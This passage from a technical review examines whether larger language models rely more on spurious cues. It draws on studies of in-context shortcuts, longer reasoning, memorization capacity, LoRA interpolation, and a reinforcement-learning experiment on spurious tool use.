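Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more when they answer directly. Their most striking result came with three examples, where accuracy fell from 56.0% to 2.8% as Llama 2 grew. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the larger models' disadvantage, and combining it with examples reversed the accuracy ranking of the three sizes.

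The fall to 2.8% comes partly from the model's preference for one answer. With three examples, Llama 2 70B was right on 99.8% of the pairs in which the second sentence does follow, so it was answering "entailment" to almost everything. A model does not have to be large to fail this way, since ChatGLM3, with 6 billion parameters, scored 100% on one kind of pair and 0% on the other. The smallest Llama 2 model was right on 58.6% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows and 56.0% of those in which it does not, which reflects a weak grasp of the task rather than robustness to the cue.

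GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, scored 84.5% on the difficult pairs with the question alone and 87.5% with three examples. It did badly on a different cue, an irrelevant clause with a negation, such as "and green is not red". When Yuan and colleagues added such a clause to the second sentence of MultiNLI pairs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, while Llama 2 13B stayed at about 54%. As with GPT-2 and OPT, the better model had the larger drop partly because its accuracy was higher to begin with, but here both models ended at about the same accuracy.

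The choice of prompt examples mattered as much as model size. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs was 60.8% with no examples, 23.8% with three ordinary MultiNLI pairs, and 60.5% with three examples from the same kinds of HANS pairs as the test. The HANS examples can include pairs whose second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, and these pairs act as counterexamples in the prompt.

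### Training a network to resist cues in its context

Language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of pretraining on text. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer specifically to learn in context, using Waterbirds (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*). They turned each photograph into a list of numbers with a frozen DINOv2 network, then trained the 80-million-parameter transformer on 2 million sequences, each with up to 512 labelled birds followed by a bird to classify. Within each label, 10% of the birds were on the wrong background, so a full sequence had about 25 birds from each minority group.

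With ordinary sequences, the network learned to ignore its context. Its worst-group accuracy was practically the same after 512 examples as after 2, because the rule for telling the birds apart was the same in every sequence and the network could store it in its weights. To prevent this, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the numbers that describe each image, using a different order for each sequence, so the network had to work out from the examples what each number meant.

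That made the network use its context but did not make it robust. In ordinary sequences the final bird comes from the same skewed mixture as the examples, so the background helps predict its label and training rewards the network for using it. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore kept the skewed examples but drew equally from all four groups when choosing the birds to classify.

The benefit was small on plain Waterbirds, because DINOv2 represents the bird much more clearly than the background. With 512 examples, a linear probe identified the label about 95% of the time but the background only about 65%. The benefit was large on a harder version, where Harutyunyan and colleagues added a strong background signal to every image. The resulting network matched and sometimes beat ERM and group DRO.

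This robustness carried over to new tasks with other spurious features only after the network had trained on a varied set of such tasks, and less reliably when the new data were very different in kind. Robustness to spurious cues in context therefore depended on the training sequences. The main experiment held the network's size fixed. Ordinary text probably resembles the skewed sequences, since a pattern that holds early in a document usually holds later too. If so, pretraining a larger model on more of the same text would do little to teach it to ignore a spurious cue in its prompt.

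### Longer reasoning as another kind of scale

Developers can also scale up a model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, without changing its parameters. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks where more reasoning might do harm. One task was to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time had a 0.73 correlation with the real grades, and the other facts were much less useful.

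With no examples in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered immediately. As its reasoning grew longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its error rose. Sleep and stress are plausible reasons for a bad grade, and longer reasoning apparently gave the model more opportunity to use them. They are not quite spurious attributes in the sense of Waterbirds, because no training set for the task made them look useful.

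Giving the models eight or sixteen examples of students with their real grades largely fixed the problem. All the models made smaller errors with examples. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, the error stayed flat as reasoning lengthened for eight of the nine models. The models often predicted a new student's grade from the grades of the most similar students in the examples.

Even without examples, the harm did not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini clearly did worse with a larger reasoning budget, while Qwen3-32B did better and several others showed no clear trend. When Gema and colleagues let the models decide how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got clearly worse. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the individual results may not hold for their successors.

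Another task tested distraction more directly by asking the models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematical statements. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five such statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

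These results seem to contradict Shortcut Suite, where reasoning helped, but the tasks differ in what reasoning can add. A model can check whether one sentence follows from another by working through the grammar, a step it skips when it answers directly. Counting two objects needs no intermediate steps, and a model can't work out by reasoning alone how much sleep affects grades in a particular group of students.

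Theory gives some support to this distinction. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) analysed transformers that learn linear regression in context, and found that extra reasoning can lower accuracy when the training data contain too little of the skill a task needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) likewise found that more reasoning could worsen answers to questions that depended mainly on knowing facts.

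Longer reasoning and larger model size also lower accuracy on different tasks. Gema and colleagues tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Accuracy on those tasks hardly fell as reasoning lengthened.

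## Whether the largest current models fit their training data exactly

Training, unlike in-context learning, changes a model's weights, so it could in principle cause the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020. That harm requires a model that labels every training example correctly, and whether a modern language model could do so depends on the stage of training. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. They usually finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

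### How much a language model can memorize

In pretraining, the label for a stretch of text is the next token. To interpolate its data, a model would have to rank the actual next token first at every position, including names and numbers that nobody could guess from the context. It would have to store those unguessable tokens, so its storage capacity limits how much data it can fit.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them is memorization. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. For $N$ strings, the amount memorized is

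$$M=704N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to string $x_i$. A model that does no better than chance scores zero, and one that reproduces every string scores $704N$. As $N$ grew, $M$ rose and then levelled off, and that level is the model's capacity. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the bits in a stored parameter are of no use for memorizing.

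Capacity per parameter depends on the model and the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only 0.785 bits per parameter from small transformers that learned random labels, so 3.6 bits is a fairly generous assumption for larger models.

### Pretraining

Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which they estimate take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can memorize 3.6 gigabytes, and the data are nearly 2,000 times larger than that.

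Seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token, while plain text takes about four bytes per token. It is therefore closer to the size of the text after good compression, which is the right quantity here because a model need not memorize what it can predict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes 3 bits of information per token. The table applies that assumption to the same example and to three open models whose developers published both numbers.

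| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity at 3.6 bits | Data at 3 bits per token | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Morris and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 3.6 GB | 5.6 TB | 1,560 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 128 GB | 12.0 TB | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 720 GB | 12.4 TB | 17 |
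| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 450 GB | 5.8 TB | 13 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek (2026) reports that 49 billion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). This design lets developers add parameters with little extra computation per token, which is why the gap is much smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues assume that all current language models have at least 100 training tokens per parameter, but V4-Pro and K2 have far fewer.

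Even so, none of these models could interpolate its pretraining data. A model cannot memorize more than its weights can hold, so this conclusion does not depend on extrapolating the 3.6-bit estimate from tiny models. At 16 bits per parameter, V4-Pro's weights would take up 3.2 terabytes and K2's 2 terabytes, well short of the 12.4 and 5.8 terabytes they would need. V4-Pro's actual weights are smaller still, because DeepSeek stores the expert sub-networks, which make up most of the model, at 4 bits per parameter.

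Repetition in the data could narrow the gap, because a model trained on the same text several times has less distinct text to memorize than its token count implies. K2's distinct text would need to be a thirteenth of its token count to match the model's estimated capacity. Developers could also narrow the gap by adding parameters faster than data. Kimi (2026) describes its newer K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the same assumptions, a model of that size could memorize about 3.4 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of K2's pretraining data.

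The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. For GPT-4, the Oxford piece uses an outside estimate of about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and calculates a capacity of about 3 bits per token, just enough to store all the training data. But that calculation counts about 30 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity is 0.36 bits per token, about an eighth of what the model would need to store the data.

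### What a model can still memorize in pretraining

V4-Pro could memorize an estimated 1.9 trillion tokens, or about 6% of its pretraining data. Many rare groups make up less than 6% of a dataset, so this estimate does not rule out that the model follows a spurious cue on most text and memorizes the exceptions.

Models do not seem to use their capacity that way on text that appears only once. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on web text, memorization rose with dataset size until it filled the model's capacity, then fell while performance on new text improved. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than unseen passages.

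The study also tested whether a model's loss on a passage can be used to tell if the passage was in its training data. A score of 0.5 on this test is no better than guessing. For the largest model in the study, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 on a small dataset and fell to 0.55 when the dataset was nine times larger. V4-Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters as that model.

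These results hold only for text without duplicates. Morris and colleagues removed repeated passages twice, because cutting an already cleaned dataset into 64-token pieces left 1–2% of the pieces identical to others. They call this step extremely important for measuring how much text a model will reproduce. A model has thousands of chances to memorize a passage that occurs thousands of times on the web, whatever its average capacity per token. It might therefore memorize a rare group well if the group's few distinct examples are widely copied.

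### Fine-tuning on a small labelled set

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 labels, each with two possible values, so its labels contain at most 4,795 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter for low-rank adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains. At the low end of that range, about 2,400 trained parameters could store every label in Waterbirds.

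A model can have enough capacity to store its training labels and still not fit them exactly. The labels of MultiNLI carry about 327,000 bits, and the largest BERT that LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned had over a thousand times that capacity but did not interpolate the dataset. Comparing capacity with label bits can therefore show that a model is too small to fit its data, but only training accuracy can show whether a model with enough capacity does fit it.

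Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, measured whether models fit their training data exactly. Ma was looking for *double descent*, in which test error falls as capacity grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Ma measured capacity by the adapter's rank. Several models were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, which a model can fit only by memorizing them. The test labels were all correct.

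One of the models was the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which sorted news articles by topic. Ma put the adapters on the attention matrices in its last six layers.

| Adapter rank | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter, new output layer only | 80.3% | 85.4% | 0.494 |
| 1 | 80.7% | 85.8% | 0.483 |
| 8 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 0.502 |
| 64 | 100% | 83.0% | 0.538 |
| 448 | 100% | 86.0% | 0.480 |
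| 1,792 | 100% | 87.8% | 0.438 |
| No adapter, same matrices trained in full | 100% | 87.2% | 0.422 |

The interpolation threshold, which Ma sets at 99% training accuracy, therefore lies between rank 8 and rank 64 for this model. At rank 64 the adapter has about 5.9 million parameters, fewer than 0.1% of the model's total, yet it fits all 5,000 labels, including the 1,000 wrong ones. The rank-1 adapter has about 92,000 parameters, also far more than it would need to store the labels, but it fits only four-fifths of them.

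A much smaller image transformer, DeiT-Tiny, crossed the threshold between ranks 16 and 24, and its test loss peaked at rank 64 after 40 epochs of training. When Ma trained for 80 epochs, the peak moved down to rank 32. After only 20 epochs there was no peak, because the low-rank models had not yet fitted their data.

These experiments show that a model with billions of parameters can easily interpolate a small fine-tuning set. They don't show what happens to a rare group, because Ma measured only average loss and accuracy. A model that relies on a spurious attribute must memorize both mislabeled examples and minority examples. But minority examples have correct labels, so the model can also learn the core feature from them, as pretrained BERT models learned about word order from the few counterexamples in MultiNLI. The curves also differ, because Qwen's performance recovered as capacity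 grew past the peak, while worst-group error in the 2020 experiments stayed high in the largest models.

Ordinary tuning on a validation set may also keep a fine-tuned model from fitting its training data exactly. When Ma used a validation set with correct labels to choose the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point for each rank on DeiT-Tiny, the rise in test loss shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. Every model chosen this way had stopped training before it reached 99% training accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues never stopped training early.

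### Whether a larger model memorizes sooner

A model with room to memorize might still learn the general rule first. Song and Ye studied this in transformers learning division modulo a prime, a task with an exact rule. Some models with capacity well above the size of the dataset learned the rule straight away. Whether a model memorized or learned the rule first depended on how quickly it could do each, so they measured how long each model took to learn the real task and to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information.

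Larger models memorized much faster. If $f$ is the fraction of its capacity that a model needs to store the labels, the number of epochs it took to memorize them was about

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

This gives about 3,100 epochs at $f=0.5$ and about 21 for a model ten times larger, with $f=0.05$. The time to learn the rule fell less steeply with size, so beyond a certain size the models memorized their training data before they learned the rule. More data reversed this order. For the two largest primes, 197 and 199, no model size consistently memorized first.

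This suggests that a larger model could stop learning from a rare group's examples sooner, because their loss is close to zero once the model has memorized them. But the models in this experiment started from random weights, and their training data had no spurious attribute. A larger pretrained model probably also learns the core feature faster, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

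### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples to fit exactly. The model writes new answers at every step and learns about them only from the reward. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. In one of its experiments, a model made three passes through 7,500 school mathematics problems, writing four answers to each problem on each pass. The rewards for these 90,000 answers therefore carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

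A model needs little capacity to learn so little information. Training only 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on these problems from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83%. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance. A model could still memorize the answers to problems that come up repeatedly, but 13 numbers cannot produce gains this large by storing solutions one by one.

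A model can nevertheless learn a spurious correlation from rewards. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. They added a cue to every factual question, then tested whether the same cue on a mathematics problem made the model search the web.

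| Cue on the factual questions | Extra searches, advanced mathematics | Extra searches, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| Label imitating an entry in a web index | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |

Each figure is the rate of search calls with the cue minus the rate without it. In Waterbirds terms, the useful tool is the label, the cue is the spurious attribute, and mathematics problems with the cue are a group missing from the training set. The training set contained no exceptions for the model to memorize. If each of the 30 training steps used 64 questions with 8 answers each, the model learned the cue from at most 15,360 rewards, or about 2 kilobytes of information.

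Yang and colleagues then added exceptions. With the answer-tag cue, the gap on advanced mathematics fell from 21.7 points to 12.1 when 90% of the questions with the cue were factual, to 11.7 at 80%, and to zero at 70%. The size of the drop between 80% and 70% is uncertain because each training run used only one random seed.

The reward did little to discourage needless searches. With the web-index label, the model made 39.2 points more searches on school problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. A needless search often doesn't reduce accuracy, since the model can ignore the results. To discourage these searches, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The gap then fell to 0.3 points or less in all six cases in the table.

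The experiment used one model size, so it cannot show whether larger models learn such cues more readily. Yang and colleagues suspect that better models might be more susceptible, because the cues worked only for the tool that the model had learned to use well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the advanced mathematics barely changed. Attaching cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. But this evidence compares two tasks, which differ in many other ways, rather than two models. Training several sizes of one model until each used both tools equally well would test the idea directly.

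### The other conditions of the 2020 result

Interpolation was only one of the conditions for the 2020 result. The table checks each condition against the three stages of training.

| Condition | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on a small set | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits every example | No: the data exceed capacity at least 13 times in the four examples | Possible, and easy with enough training | No fixed set of labels to fit |
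| Rare groups get extra weight | No | Only if the developer has group labels | Not in the tool-use experiment |
| The spurious attribute usually matches the label | Differs from cue to cue | 95% in Waterbirds, less in many datasets | The effect appeared at 80% and above |
| The spurious feature is clearer than the core one | Unknown | Less likely with good pretrained features | Probably, since the cue was a fixed piece of text |
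| Largest model measured directly | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion, without group accuracy | 7 billion, at one size |

Pretraining minimizes an average over all tokens, much like ERM, and web text has no group labels. A pretrained model may well do badly on a rare group, but pretraining used no group weights, so extra size cannot have cancelled their benefit as it did in 2020. Since the models do not fit their pretraining data exactly, group weights or extra copies of rare text would probably still work, as weighting did in the linear classifiers of Stromberg and colleagues, if developers could find that text.

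Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the stage where all the conditions could hold, but larger pretrained models may weaken the last of them. DINOv2, for example, represents the bird in Waterbirds more clearly than the background, whereas the spurious feature was the clearer one in the 2020 simulation. When the label depends on a subtle property, such as the tone of a comment, the spurious feature could still be clearer even in a very large model.

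Changes in the final stages of training are also making interpolation less likely. DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate copy of its base model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, then improves each copy by reinforcement learning. It then trains a single final model to match these specialists' output probabilities on answers that the final model writes. A specialist could interpolate its fine-tuning examples, but the final model learns from text that changes as it trains. The final model could still inherit a specialist's reliance on a spurious cue, as student models did from biased teacher models on Waterbirds and CelebA.

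The closest match to the 2020 set-up would be a model with billions of parameters that a developer fine-tunes with group weights until it fits a small dataset. Ma's experiment used a model of that size and fitted the data perfectly, but it had no groups. LaBonte and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy in networks that fitted their data, but the largest had about 109 million parameters, one-seventieth as many as Ma's Qwen model, and they balanced the classes instead of the groups.
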